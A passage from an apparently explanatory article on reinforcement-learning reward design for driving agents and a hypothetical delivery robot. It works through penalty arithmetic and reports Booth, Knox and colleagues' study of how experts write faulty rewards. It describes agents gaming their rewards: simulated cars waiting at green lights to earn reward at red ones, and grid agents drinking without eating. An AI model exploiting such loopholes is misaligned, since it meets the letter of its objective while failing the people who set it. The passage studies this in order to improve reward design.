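so p is about 83%. By this reward, a car that crashes on one crossing in seven should still drive. The strictest of the nine rewards would accept a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. The multiple is rough, and the earlier version put it at 4,666, but both figures are far beyond any acceptable risk. (One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

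The delivery robot's reward passes the second check in stage 3, since a robot that keeps to the limit but strikes someone halfway scores 30 − 6,000 = −5,970. It does worse on the third. If q is the share of trips that end in a strike halfway, driving within the limit and staying at the depot score the same when

$$60\,(1-q) + q\,(30 - T) = 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q = \frac{60}{30+T}$$

With T = 6,000, q is 1%, so staying at the depot scores higher only if the robot would hit someone on more than one trip in a hundred. If the designer accepts at most one strike in 10,000 trips, T has to be about 600,000.

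A penalty that large could lead the robot into the inaction trap. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy or gradually raising the collision weight from a small value to its true value, but they did not test this advice. If the designer of the delivery robot stops at 6,000 because training becomes unstable, the strike rate needs a separate test. About 30,000 realistic trips without a strike would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 10,000.

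Loopholes are harder to find by reading a reward's definition. When *CaRL* reproduced the Roach reward, some cars learned to wait at green lights. A car standing at a red light earns the full reward for correct speed, and red lights in the simulator last much longer than green ones, so waiting for the next red was an easy way to earn reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a task as complex as driving, and it found no automatic way to check.

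### How experts design rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how people trained in reinforcement learning write rewards. They observed 30 participants from four US research universities for an hour each: a postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates. Each participant received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

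The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and on each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They could train agents, study the results and revise their choices before submitting a final version.

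A reward of 1 when fed and 0 otherwise specifies this task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added hints, such as a reward for not being thirsty. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it fed the agent as well as the best policy for the exact reward. Sixteen of the 30 rewards (53%) failed this test in at least one layout of the grid. Twenty-five passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only the easy layout would have missed most of the faulty rewards.

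The most common cause, seen in 83% of participants, was rating how good each situation is without adding up the rewards over an episode. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. An agent can collect up to 60 points under these rewards by staying at the water and drinking without eating, even though the order of the ratings looks sensible. An agent that goes for food risks losing a point on every step back to the water. A designer makes the same mistake by basing a penalty on the gain from a single step when the violation earns reward later.

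Participants who designed rewards by trial and error also fitted them to particular algorithms. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues also tested 5,196 rewards by computer. With one of these rewards, the agent stayed fed for 5,000 to 20,000 steps over all of training when the discount factor was 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 when it was 0.8. The ranking of rewards under one discount factor barely predicted their ranking under another. A penalty weight tuned for one set-up may therefore fail in another, even on the same task.

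The study gave mostly students an hour on one toy task, so the 53% is not an estimate for professional engineers. But the participants chose only four numbers, and someone designing a driving reward has many more chances to make the same mistakes. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 22 had used trial and error for their latest reward and 7 had found an agent exploiting a loophole. Only 2 had scored example trips, which takes a few minutes and would have exposed the flaw Knox and colleagues found, where a reward scores crashing above parking.

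Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to state the problem and one to help the algorithm learn. For the delivery robot, the first would have a fixed strike penalty of 600,000, and the designer would use it to compare finished policies. The second would have the three training stages, which the designer could change for a different algorithm without changing the standard the robot has to meet.
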